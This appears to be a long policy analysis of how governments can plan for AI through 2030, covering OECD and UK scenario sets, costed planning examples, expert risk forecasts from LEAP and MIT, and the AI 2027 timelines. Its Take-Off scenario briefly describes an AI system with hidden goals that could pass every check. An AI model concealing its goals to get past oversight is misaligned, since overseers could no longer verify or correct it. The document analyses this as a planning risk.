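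The form of payment also affects the indicator. If employers know that a hiring subsidy will start when the gap reaches 4 points, they have a reason to delay hiring as it approaches that level, which would widen it. Payments to workers don't give employers that reason to wait. Publicity about the gap could also widen it. Students who read that AI is replacing junior programmers may choose other subjects, and employment of young programmers would then fall even if firms still wanted to hire them. An official watching only the employment gap would mistake that fall for jobs lost to AI. Vacancy and pay data would help distinguish the two causes, since a shortage of applicants should leave more jobs unfilled and raise starting pay.

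## Government scenarios for AI in 2030: planning without probabilities

A trigger for help to young workers depends on one or two indicators. A department planning a whole service for 2030 also has to consider what AI systems will be able to do, who will sell them, how safe they will be and whether the public will accept them. No single probability covers all these questions, and in 2026 two official bodies published sets of scenarios without assigning them probabilities.

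In February, the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, published *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (2026), in which Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues describe four ways the abilities of AI systems could develop. In June, the UK's Government Office for Science published *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which has five scenarios and updates a set from 2023.

### Four trajectories and five scenarios

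Hobbs and colleagues wrote four scenarios, each with the best AI systems improving at a different speed. To develop the scenarios, they reviewed research, interviewed experts and extended past trends.

| OECD trajectory | What AI systems can do in 2030 |
|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Tasks that take a person hours, with unreliable results and a lot of human support |
| Progress slows | Well-defined tasks that take a person hours or days, with people reviewing important decisions |
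| Progress continues | Many professional computer tasks that take a person a month, with only broad directions |
| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people at cognitive tasks, and revise their own broad goals |

Which of these scenarios happens depends on unsettled technical questions. For a decade, developers improved their models mainly by training them with more data and computing power, and that method may or may not keep working. Since 2024 they have also trained models to reason step by step, by rewarding answers that a computer can check. The gains have been fastest in mathematics and coding, and may not carry over to work where answers are hard to check. Evidence on whether AI speeds up software development is mixed. Hobbs and colleagues cite two trials in which coding assistants made programmers 26% and 30% faster, and a third in which the assistants made experienced programmers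 about 20% slower. Hobbs and colleagues are more confident about the supply of computing power. On one estimate, developers could train a model with 10,000 times the computing power used for GPT-4 by 2030, when electricity would start to limit further growth.

The Government Office for Science also covers the consequences for jobs, security and international relations. For the 2023 set, it chose five uncertainties and defined two extreme outcomes for each, which gives 32 combinations. It removed the self-contradictory ones, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five they found most varied and informative. In 2026 it rewrote the scenarios, replaced one and split one of the uncertainties in two. It now scores each scenario from 1 to 5 on six scales.

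| Scenario | Capability | Wide access to AI | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The OECD paper offers governments a baseline and leaves them to work out what each trajectory would mean for their policies. The Government Office for Science gives departments three exercises: choosing a future they want and working back to the steps that would lead there, testing a policy in all five scenarios, and asking how a shock would upset their plans. The scenarios include no new action by the UK government, so that departments can add their own.

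Neither body says how likely its scenarios are. Hobbs and colleagues conclude that the evidence can't rule out any of the four trajectories, and the experts they consulted had little confidence in their own ability to predict progress. The Government Office for Science treats likelihood as outside its scope and argues that more data or calculation can't resolve this kind of uncertainty.

Its report still contains judgements of likelihood. One key finding is that a few companies will probably continue to dominate the most advanced AI, yet in the Open Frontier scenario many companies and countries compete. An official who accepts the finding will give that scenario less weight. The British set also has no equivalent of the OECD's scenario in which progress stalls, because even its lowest capability score represents systems substantially better than those of 2026.

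Evidence since then favours the British scenarios on that point. In the OECD's stall scenario, progress stalls after 2025, when AI systems can do tasks that take people hours. Faisal reported that by November 2026 the newest models could complete tasks that take people about a working week. Progress could still stall, but it would do so at a higher level of capability.

The two sets of scenarios agree in places, but they are not fully independent. Hamish Hobbs, who drafted the OECD paper, is one of the outside experts the Government Office for Science thanks, and both documents describe the robots in their fastest scenarios in almost the same words.

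### Testing one policy in all five UK scenarios

Suppose the department that pays unemployment benefit wants AI to handle most of its casework. It plans to sign a ten-year contract with one American company in 2027 and halve the number of caseworkers by 2030. The conditions this hypothetical plan faces below come from the British scenarios.

| Scenario | Can AI do the casework? | Number of claims | Main problem |
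|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Only the routine parts | Little changed | The department has dismissed people it still needs |
| Open Frontier | Only the routine parts | Higher, after layoffs in finance, technology and professional services | Cyberattacks are frequent, and models that anyone can download would do the job for less |
| Augmented Growth | Yes, with people reviewing most of it | Little changed | Computing power is scarce, and staff struggle when the system fails |
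| Transformation Economy | Yes, with little supervision | At recession levels | Two American companies dominate the market as claims surge and tax revenue falls |
| Take-Off | Yes, better than experts | Above recession levels | The leading system has hidden goals, and nobody can verify its reasoning |

The plan works well only in Augmented Growth. In Transformation Economy, the software works, but unemployment drives up claims when the department has the least power to bargain with its supplier. Take-Off is the hardest scenario to plan for, because a system that conceals its goals could pass every check. Several years of accurate payments would be little evidence that it was safe.

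Two changes would help in most scenarios. A contract that the department could leave after two years would let it switch to a cheaper model in Open Frontier and benefit from falling prices in Slow Burn. The department could also delay the job cuts until the software had handled real claims for a year, and keep a reserve of staff who can process claims by hand. In Augmented Growth, it would seldom need the reserve, so keeping one would be a poor use of money.

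The Department of Health and Social Care carried out a similar exercise, which the Government Office for Science presents as a model for others. The department assumed that AI would be highly capable and used only the Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off scenarios. In both of the scenarios it left out, public attitudes deter some uses of AI in health care, so a plan that relies on AI to shorten waiting lists could fail in either of them.

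### The dispute over climate scenarios

Climate scientists had argued about missing probabilities 25 years earlier. In 2000 the IPCC published 40 scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions and described them all as equally sound. In the climate models of the time, these scenarios led to warming of between 1.4°C and 5.8°C by 2100.

Stephen Schneider, a climatologist at Stanford University, objected in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (2001) that policymakers can't judge a risk without some idea of its probability. He argued that if experts refused to give probabilities, people using the scenarios would supply their own, with less knowledge. He also showed that giving every scenario equal weight didn't solve this, because the chance of passing a given level of warming then depended on which scenarios and climate models people included.

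Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had helped to write the scenarios, replied in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (2001) that any probabilities would be expert opinion and would make the uncertainty look smaller than it was. Physical scientists can often estimate a probability by repeating a measurement, but nobody can rerun a century of population growth, invention and politics. Emissions also depend on what people decide to do.

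Their point about decisions matters most to those who can change the outcome. A large country setting its climate policy can't treat future emissions as outside its control. A coastal town has almost no effect on global emissions but still has to decide how high to build its sea wall. The British government is in both positions with AI. It has little control over how fast American companies improve their models but a good deal over how its hospitals and benefit offices use them.

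Schneider's prediction that users would supply the missing probabilities themselves came true with a later set of climate scenarios. RCP8.5, the highest of the four pathways, assumed very high emissions and no new climate policy. It had no assigned probability, but many researchers called it "business as usual", which readers understood as the course the world was on. In *Emissions – the 'business as usual' story is misleading* (2020), Hausfather and Peters pointed out that the pathway required coal use to grow about fivefold by 2100, and asked researchers to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely one. Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy defended the pathway in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions* (2020), arguing that total emissions since 2005 had stayed within about 1% of it. Both claims can be true, because a pathway can match 15 years of data and still be implausible by the end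 of the century.

AI scenarios are open to the same misreading. Readers could take "Progress continues" for the default, but its meaning depends on the trend it was based on. Hobbs and colleagues illustrate their trajectories with the 80% time horizon on software tasks. METR's May 2026 reading of 3 hours and 6 minutes was 5.75 doublings short of a working month of 167 hours. At seven months per doubling, the long-run rate that both official documents cite, AI systems would reach a month in September 2029, close to the scenario's date. At the more recent rate of four months, they would reach it in April 2028. If they could still manage only month-long tasks in 2030, progress would have slowed from that recent rate, at least in software.

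The scenarios include no new UK policy, which creates another risk of misreading them. In Transformation Economy, unemployment reaches recession levels and the government takes no new action. Anyone who quotes that as a forecast is assuming that ministers would not respond.

### RAND's advice

In their review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues mostly side with Grübler and Nakicenovic. They advise planners to spend less time debating precise probabilities and to prepare for scenarios that are plausible, consequential and challenging, especially where little preparation exists. They point out that defence planners prepare for a conflict over Taiwan without first agreeing how likely it is.

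That is good advice about precision, but the decision still depends on probability. Defence planners can't prepare for everything either, and when they call one conflict plausible and another far-fetched, they are ranking them by likelihood. Sarma and colleagues do the same when they don't develop a scenario for a long stagnation in AI, though they accept that it could happen. They also recommend forecasting tournaments on questions that resolve within six to 24 months, so that forecasters build a track record.

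Their most useful contribution is to separate policies that make sense on any timetable from those that depend on one. Governments will benefit from technical experts, the ability to test AI systems and forums for international coordination whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050. Strict near-term safety requirements make sense only if it arrives soon, and waiting for evidence of job losses makes sense only if change is slow enough to allow a response. But even the first group depends partly on timing, because those policies take time to put in place. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that many of their recommended preparations would come too late if human-level AI arrives by 2029, as some company leaders predict.

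For policies that depend on timing, they suggest developments that should prompt a reassessment. Their examples include the automation of more than half of AI research and AI systems completing software projects that take several weeks on their own. If Faisal's figure of a working week is right and the doubling time stays at four months, AI systems would complete three-week tasks around the middle of 2027, and real projects of that length perhaps later. An official who drops a slow scenario after such a development has judged it less likely, even without writing down a probability.

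Language models did the primary drafting of the review in late 2025, which affects how far readers can rely on it. The models were GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The human researchers found citations to nonexistent papers, outdated facts and overconfident claims in the drafts, and each of them later checked every reference. Such checks catch false statements more reliably than missing arguments, though the researchers say they watched for blind spots that the models might share. The models also come from companies whose future the review discusses, although Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasters be independent of the organisations they forecast. Readers can judge the planning advice on its reasoning, but the review only summarises other people's estimates of the pace of AI and adds no independent evidence.

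### What a department can decide without probabilities

The benefits department can settle some questions from the scenarios alone. Suppose it estimates what each plan would cost over five years, including late and mistaken payments. The figures below are invented and in millions of pounds.

| Plan | Slow Burn | Open Frontier | Augmented Growth | Transformation Economy | Take-Off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
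| Keep the present system | 500 | 580 | 500 | 750 | 800 |
| Ten-year contract, half the staff | 560 | 700 | 300 | 800 | 900 |
| Contract with an early exit, reserve staff | 450 | 500 | 360 | 600 | 700 |

The contract with an early exit costs less than the present system in every scenario. The department can therefore reject the present system without assigning probabilities to the scenarios, as long as the five scenarios cover the futures that matter and the department trusts the cost estimates.

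The ten-year contract is harder to rule out. It costs £60 million less than the flexible one in Augmented Growth but £110 million more in Slow Burn and £200 million more in each of the other three. Suppose the five scenarios are the only possibilities and Augmented Growth has probability p. The case most favourable to the ten-year contract is the one where all the remaining probability falls on Slow Burn. Even then, the contract has the lower expected cost only if

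60p > 110(1 − p), which means p > 110/170, or about 65%.

A minister who signs it to save money is therefore acting as though Augmented Growth has at least a 65% chance. Even if the minister never thought of a number, colleagues can calculate this probability from the decision and ask whether anyone believes it.

Some choices depend on a probability that the scenarios can't provide. Suppose the department could spend £30 million on a separate backup system that would prevent £400 million of losses in Take-Off but be useless in the other scenarios. By the cost-loss rule, the system is worth buying if the probability of Take-Off is above 30/400, or 7.5%. The department can use the scenario to see why it might want a backup, but not to tell whether the chance of Take-Off is 2% or 20%.

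Officials can't infer from the number of scenarios that each has a one-in-five chance, because that number depends on how the Government Office for Science arranged its material. Two of the five scenarios in the 2023 set covered AI systems that pursue goals their operators did not intend. Because they overlapped, the office merged them in 2026 and added Augmented Growth, partly to balance risks with opportunities. An official who gave each scenario an equal chance would have put the risk of such systems at 40% before the merger and 20% after it, with no new evidence about AI.

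Experts could estimate the probability of each whole scenario, as some panels have done with broad descriptions of AI progress. This would improve on counting, but it works better for the OECD's trajectories, which divide a single scale, than for the British scenarios, which can overlap or turn into one another. Each added detail also makes a scenario less likely to come true in full. The department needs a narrower forecast, such as the chance that its AI system will fail by 2030 in a way that stops payments. If estimates ranged from 2% to 20%, some would fall below the 7.5% threshold and others above it, which would give the department a reason to pay for a better forecast.

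## An expert panel's risk estimates under slow and rapid AI progress

Officials can't calculate the probability of an AI disaster from past disasters because there have been too few. The usual substitute is to ask many informed people and combine their answers. The Forecasting Research Institute does this every month with its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which began in June 2025 and will run through 2028. In mid-2026, it asked the panel how likely AI was to cause a global catastrophe if progress was slow and if it was rapid.

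### The panel and its scenarios

The panel has 339 experts (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). *Introducing LEAP* lists 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public answer the same questions.

The experts' professions make little difference to their forecasts. Of 408 comparisons between groups of experts, 32 (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, when chance alone would produce about 5%. Individuals differ far more, and Murphy and colleagues attribute about half of the variation in forecasts to disagreement between people and the other half to each person's uncertainty.

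For questions about the pace of progress, the institute describes three levels of ability that AI might reach by the end of 2030. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) summarises them as follows.

| Scenario | Research | Software | Physical work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student | Does half of the freelance jobs that take a person a day | Unloads the dishwasher in some homes |
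| Moderate | Runs laboratories that make rapid advances in solar cells | Does almost all freelance jobs that take a person five days | Washes dishes as fast as people do, and drives taxis anywhere |
| Rapid | Finishes years of research in months or days | Surpasses every freelance engineer | Helps in any home or factory |

An ability counts only if an AI system is as cheap and reliable as a person, but it counts whether or not anyone uses it. Forecasters pick the scenario that fits best overall, so a complete halt in progress would count as slow. Even so, the slow scenario itself includes a good deal of progress from 2025. If METR's tasks are a fair guide to freelance work, AI systems had probably reached that scenario's level for software by late 2026.

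The institute asked experts what share of the panel would choose each scenario when looking back from the end of 2030. In 2025 the average expert answered 28% for slow and 23% for rapid, which leaves 49% for moderate. The institute first published these figures as probabilities, then corrected its wording after readers objected. An expert could answer 23% for rapid either because they were sure that 23% of the panel would choose it or because they saw a 23% chance that everyone would.

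Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues asked a different group how likely rapid and slow AI progress were. Economists gave rapid progress an average probability of 14.0% and slow progress 38.6%. Superforecasters gave 12.6% and 45.0%, respectively.

### The forecasts of mid-2026

LEAP's ninth survey ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines a global catastrophe as the death of over a tenth of the world's population within five years, which would be more than 800 million people at today's population. The median expert gave these probabilities that AI would cause such a catastrophe.

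| By | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 | 0.92 points |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 | 4 points |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 | 8 points |

The institute's headline claim is that rapid progress makes a catastrophe roughly five times as likely. That matches the panel's estimates for 2050 and 2100, but the ratio for 2030 is 12.5. The ratio may shrink after 2030 because the scenarios specify AI's abilities only for that year, so a world with slow progress until then could still develop equally dangerous systems by 2050. For a planner weighing costs against losses, the difference in percentage points matters more than the ratio, and that difference is smallest for 2030.

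In both scenarios, at least 90% of the risk this century falls after 2030. A safeguard that takes ten years to build could therefore be useful even if progress is rapid.

Both optimists and pessimists on the panel thought faster progress was more dangerous because it would leave governments and societies less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead governments to impose safeguards before anything killed a tenth of humanity. Their estimates therefore already allow for some safeguards, and an official who lowers the 5% to account for planned safeguards may be counting them twice.

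The panel also estimated the risk of catastrophe from all causes, including war and disease. With rapid progress, the median expert put the total risk by 2100 at 15% and attributed about two-thirds of it to AI. With slow progress, AI's share was roughly 30%.

The experts considered smaller disasters much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause at least $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster said 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Assuming such an event does happen, the experts gave a 50% chance that it would come by 2035 and a 25% chance that it would come by 2031. Forecasters most often expected it to come from a cyberattack or from errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure.

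**Democratic backsliding.** Two of the world's ten largest economies, China and Russia, are authoritarian on the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index. The median expert expects about the same number in 2040. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert sees a roughly 25% chance that two of the other eight join them, and a 5% chance that the total reaches five or more. These answers don't show how much of the risk comes from rapid progress, because the general forecast is a number of countries and the rapid-progress forecast is a probability.

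**Cybercrime.** Victims reported nearly $21 billion of losses to the FBI in 2025, about twice the 2022 figure. The median expert expects $46 billion in 2031 with slow progress and $70 billion, or 52% more, with rapid progress. In the rapid case, experts saw a one-in-four chance of at least $93 billion. Even the $70 billion forecast implies slower growth than the roughly 27% a year between 2022 and 2025, which would bring losses to about $87 billion in 2031.

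The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The experts gave 25% by 2028 and 75% by 2034. Those who expected early action pointed to Anthropic's decision to hold back its Mythos model and to powers under the EU's AI Act that would take effect in August 2026. Those who expected it later thought that companies' voluntary restraint would replace government action, or that governments would regulate how people use models instead of blocking their release.

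On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government used its export-control powers to order the suspension of all foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The institute did not count this because the question was about initial release, and Anthropic had already released both models. That is a fair reading of the question, but a European company that had built its software on Fable 5 would still have lost access. Such a company needs a forecast of losing a model it already uses, and the panel's 50% estimate covers only initial release.

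### From two scenarios to one decision

To use the catastrophe forecasts, a planner has to combine them with the probability of each scenario. Suppose a government could spend £5 billion on emergency stores of food and medicine. The stores would not make a catastrophe less likely, but they would prevent £200 billion of losses if AI caused one by 2050 (these sums are invented). By the cost-loss rule, the stores are worth buying if the probability of such a catastrophe is above 5/200, or 2.5%.

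If rapid progress has probability q and progress is otherwise slow, the risk by 2050 is

5% × q + 1% × (1 − q).

With q at 25%, the risk is 1.25% + 0.75% = 2%, and the government should not buy the stores. With q at 50%, the risk is 2.5% + 0.5% = 3%, and the government should buy them. The decision changes when q reaches 37.5%. The pace of AI progress affects the decision only because the risk threshold lies between 1% and 5%.

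This calculation leaves out moderate progress, which the panel thinks is most likely. If the 28%, 49% and 23% were true probabilities and the risk under moderate progress lay between the risks under slow and rapid progress, the total risk would be between 1.9% and 3.9%, a range that includes the threshold. The government would learn more from a good estimate of the risk under moderate progress than from a more exact figure for the chance of rapid progress.

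Applying the formula to these figures is also mathematically flawed, because the formula is correct for one person's probabilities, but the 1% and the 5% are medians across many people. The person who gives the median answer to one question may not give the median answer to another. An example with three invented experts shows how much this can matter.

| Expert | Chance of rapid progress | Risk if slow | Risk if rapid | Overall risk |
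|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 0.1% | 5% | 0.6% |
| B | 25% | 1% | 2% | 1.25% |
| C | 60% | 5% | 40% | 26% |

The medians of the first three columns of figures are 25%, 1% and 5%, which the formula combines into 2%. But the median of the experts' own overall risks is 1.25%, and the average is 9.3%. At a threshold of 2.5%, the government would buy the stores if it used the average but not if it used either of the other figures. The sound method is to calculate each expert's overall risk before summarising. Someone still has to choose between the median and the average, because the median doesn't reflect how high expert C's estimate is, while the average depends mostly on it.

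Another mismatch is that the panel gave its scenario answers in 2025 and its catastrophe forecasts in 2026, and its views shifted in between. Members who took part in both surveys rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where 10 means an impact comparable to the rise of humans. Over nine months, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. If the panel's view of rapid progress has moved in the same direction, the 23% figure is out of date.

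### Slow progress and a deliberate slowdown

The experts estimated how dangerous the world would be if progress turned out to be slow, not what would happen if a government slowed it down. Progress might turn out slow because the technology is harder than people expect, or because a recession cuts investment, and the risk in those cases may differ from the risk under a treaty or a ban. The 4-point gap in 2050 is therefore not an estimate of the benefit of slowing AI down.

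The gap may also reflect things that tend to accompany rapid progress. In an invented example, the average risk by 2050 is 4 points higher under rapid progress than under slow progress. An arms race between governments adds 6 points to the risk, and it occurs in 60% of the worlds with rapid progress but only 10% of those with slow progress. The race therefore adds 3.6 points to the average risk under rapid progress and 0.6 under slow progress, which accounts for 3 of the 4 points. Speed itself accounts for only 1, so a treaty that slowed AI without ending the race would reduce the risk by 1 point. A treaty that also ended the race would reduce it much more, and one that drove development into secret military programmes could increase it.

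The cybercrime forecasts illustrate the difference between evidence and cause. For 2026, the median expert expected losses of $25 billion if AI progress by 2030 was slow and $31 billion if it was rapid. The forecasts differ because rapid progress by 2030 would suggest that AI was already improving faster in 2026, not because AI's capabilities in 2030 could affect losses in 2026.

To decide whether to slow AI progress, a government needs forecasts conditional on the policy itself. The distinction between these and other forecasts also caused trouble for Covid-19 forecasters. Experts can answer questions about a policy's effects. Karger and colleagues asked their respondents how much each of six policies, including retraining for workers, would change economic growth and the share of people in the workforce.

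### The forecasters' record on AI

The Forecasting Research Institute had already tried to settle the disagreement about AI risk through debate. In its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, it brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts and rewarded them for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. The median superforecaster gave a 2.13% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe of the same size as in the 2026 survey by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 12%. Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies AI scenarios, quotes the organisers as puzzled that the two sides did not converge after months of debate and millions of words.

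A follow-up project brought together 22 people, some worried about AI and some sceptical, to look for the source of their disagreement. They did not converge either. They searched for short-term questions whose answers would bring the two sides closer, but the best one would have closed only about 5% of the gap, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*.

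The tournament's superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on 38 short-range questions that resolved by mid-2025, and both groups did much better than educated members of the public. Both also underestimated AI progress. In 2022, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in summer 2025. The Brier scores for those forecasts are 0.95 and 0.84 (lower is better), while a 50% forecast would have scored 0.25.

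LEAP's members have made the same mistake. In 2025 the median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by 2030. AI had reached 94% by September 2026, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), in which Todd, a member of the panel, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened.

- Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026. The two companies had passed $100 billion by July.
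- Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025. The figure was 5.7%.
- In a survey from December 2024, the median AI researcher expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve an unsolved problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions in mathematics. AI appears to have solved one in September 2026, though mathematicians have yet to validate the proof.
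- Most forecasters expected no large effect on economic growth or employment by now, and they were right.

Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and experts did somewhat better. The heads of AI companies were a little too optimistic. Todd estimates that what they expected to happen in six months took between six and 18 months. He also rates AI 2027, the fast-moving scenario that the next section examines, as one of the more accurate forecasts.

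Todd chose which forecasts to score and included his own, but the misses are too large and consistent for that to explain them. They are not independent, though. Todd says many of his own errors arose because he didn't know in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. If others did the same, a dozen wrong forecasts may reflect one shared mistake.

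The forecasters' mistake was also about what AI can do, and they did better at predicting its effects on the economy. Their record is therefore a good reason to raise the chance of rapid progress, but a much weaker reason to raise the panel's 5% estimate of the risk if progress is rapid. For the government with the emergency stores, raising the chance of rapid progress from 25% to 50% would be enough to change the decision.

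### Forecasts for 2100

Evidence on long-range forecasting is scarce because researchers have to wait decades for results. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, examined predictions that experts made in 1988 and 1997, some of them for 25 years ahead. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not which borders would change, so some long-range forecasts are worth having. But AI lacks the slow change and long history that make nuclear programmes and borders easier to forecast.

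The organisers of a forecasting tournament can't yet check answers about 2100 against results, so they need another way to reward careful forecasts. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* recommends reciprocal scoring, in which forecasters earn points for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. The 2022 tournament used it for long-range questions. This method gives people a reason to think hard, but a forecaster who notices something the rest of the group has missed will lose points for saying so. The paper argues that better forecasts could save many lives even if forecasting improves only for events one to five years ahead.

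We would not learn much by waiting until 2030 either. Suppose one forecaster gives a 1% chance of catastrophe by then and another gives 0.08%. If no catastrophe happens, the first forecaster will have given that outcome a 99% chance and the second 99.92%. This favours the second forecaster by less than 1%, so anyone who thought the two equally credible beforehand should still think them almost equally credible.

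Estimates of very small probabilities also depend heavily on how the question is asked. In a survey that the institute published in 2023, the median answer for human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages. When they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million. Experts used to working with probabilities may give more consistent answers, but even their estimates don't justify treating the difference between 0.08% and 0.2% as meaningful.

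A planner can still use such estimates when they are far from the threshold. For the emergency stores, the 2% estimate is too close to the 2.5% threshold to settle the decision, but a measure with a threshold of 0.1% would be worth buying even if the true risk were a tenth of the estimate.

### Why the MIT study's figures are so much higher

In the same month that LEAP's survey closed, researchers at MIT published estimates that look far more alarming, in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Noetel and colleagues, 2026). They surveyed 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk in three rounds between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer, read a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and then answer again.

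For 18 of the 24 risks, the experts estimated more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if companies and governments carried on as usual. According to the trade news site PPC Land (2026), the highest estimates were 21.5% for dangerous capabilities, such as deception and weapons development, and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. Both fell to 12% when the experts assumed governments and companies took practical steps to reduce the harm. LEAP's median expert gave a probability of only 1% by 2030, even assuming rapid progress.

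Most of the gap comes from the groups' different definitions of a catastrophe. In the MIT study, one million deaths were enough, while LEAP's definition requires about 800 times as many. The MIT study also counted a financial loss of more than $100 billion with no deaths, the collapse of infrastructure across a continent, and harm on a similar scale to democracy or human rights.

A loss of $100 billion is not especially rare. LEAP's median expert expects Americans to report $35 billion in cybercrime losses for 2028 alone, even if AI progress is slow. Not all of those losses will involve AI, but if respondents added up losses over five years, AI-enabled fraud could pass $100 billion without any single dramatic event. At least one MIT panellist added up small losses, using the lost wages of 200 graphic designers to argue that AI had already done substantial harm.

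LEAP's question about smaller disasters is a closer match because it has the same $100 billion threshold. Multiplying the experts' 62% chance of such an event by the one-in-four chance that it happens by 2031 gives about 15%, which is close to the MIT figures for single risks, although combining medians this way is only a rough guide. LEAP's question is easier to satisfy because 50 deaths are enough, but harder because it requires a particular event rather than a gradual accumulation of harm.

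The MIT figures can't be added to give a total because the 18 risks overlap heavily. For example, a single AI-assisted attack on a power grid could count under both dangerous capabilities and cyberattacks. If the risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, there would be an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe in five years. The choice of experts may explain some of the remaining difference. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues, and 79% of the MIT panel came from Europe or North America.

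The two sets of figures suit different decisions. An insurer deciding how much capital to hold against a $100 billion loss can learn something from the MIT study and from LEAP's question about smaller disasters. A government planning for mass deaths should use LEAP's catastrophe forecasts instead of the 21.5% figure, which is more than 20 times the median expert's estimate of that risk for 2030 under rapid progress and more than 250 times the estimate under slow progress.

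## AI 2027 and its revisions: planning on a forecast that keeps moving

LEAP's risk estimates depend heavily on how fast AI improves. The AI Futures Project, a small group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has published forecasts of that pace, with dates, since April 2025. In the winter of 2025–26 it moved its dates later, and it then moved them earlier again, by several years in some cases. All of this happened within 20 months, which is less time than many public programmes take to set up.

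The group's best-known work, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), is a story about a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems speed up its research until they surpass people in 2027. The story then splits into two endings, one in which the race between developers continues and a more hopeful one in which they slow down. The authors wrote it one period at a time, each following from the last, then scrapped the result and did it again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They say they aimed for accuracy and weren't recommending either ending.

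### The most likely year and the median

The authors set AI 2027 in the year they thought most likely. In November 2025 they added a note saying that their medians, the dates by which they saw a 50% chance, were somewhat later. A median can fall later than the most likely year because a new technology can't arrive before today but could take decades, so the probabilities have a long tail on the late side.

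| Year of arrival | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10% | 10% |
| 2027 | 20% | 30% |
| 2028 | 16% | 46% |
| 2029 | 11% | 57% |
| 2030–2032 | 19% | 76% |
| 2033–2040 | 14% | 90% |
| Later or never | 10% | 100% |

The technology is most likely to arrive in 2027, but the median is 2029, and there is a 70% chance that it will not have arrived by the end of 2027. A forecaster with these beliefs could honestly write a story in which it arrives in 2027 and still bet that it won't arrive by the end of that year.

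The details of a story make it even less likely. In the AXRP podcast episode *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, who co-wrote the story, recalls giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals that the AI systems develop in it.

Many readers took 2027 as the predicted date anyway. In April 2026 the news site Observer wrote that "that prophesied AGI moment" (artificial general intelligence) was one year away. In Japan, 一色 (2026) reported in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* that the project had pushed its date back about four years, from 2027 to 2031. That compares a most likely year (2027) with a central estimate (2031). When *AI 2027* came out, Lifland's own median for an AI that surpasses human programmers was already 2030, because he suspected undiscovered mistakes in the group's model. The 2031 date is only about a year later. The group's models moved further. According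 to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the December 2025 version put full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* did.

### How the AI Futures Model works

The model estimates when AI will reach a series of milestones.

- An Automated Coder is good enough at programming that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code.
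- A superhuman AI researcher is good enough that the company would rather rely on AI alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI.
- A top-expert-dominating AI is better than the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
- A superintelligence is much better than the best humans at those tasks.

The model measures progress in effective compute, which is the computing power used for training, adjusted for more efficient software. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) estimates how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need. The oldest of its three methods extends METR's time horizon to the task length that an Automated Coder would manage, but nobody knows that length. Another method uses the leading company's annual revenue, which has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines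 many test results. The forecasters guess how much revenue would go with an Automated Coder.

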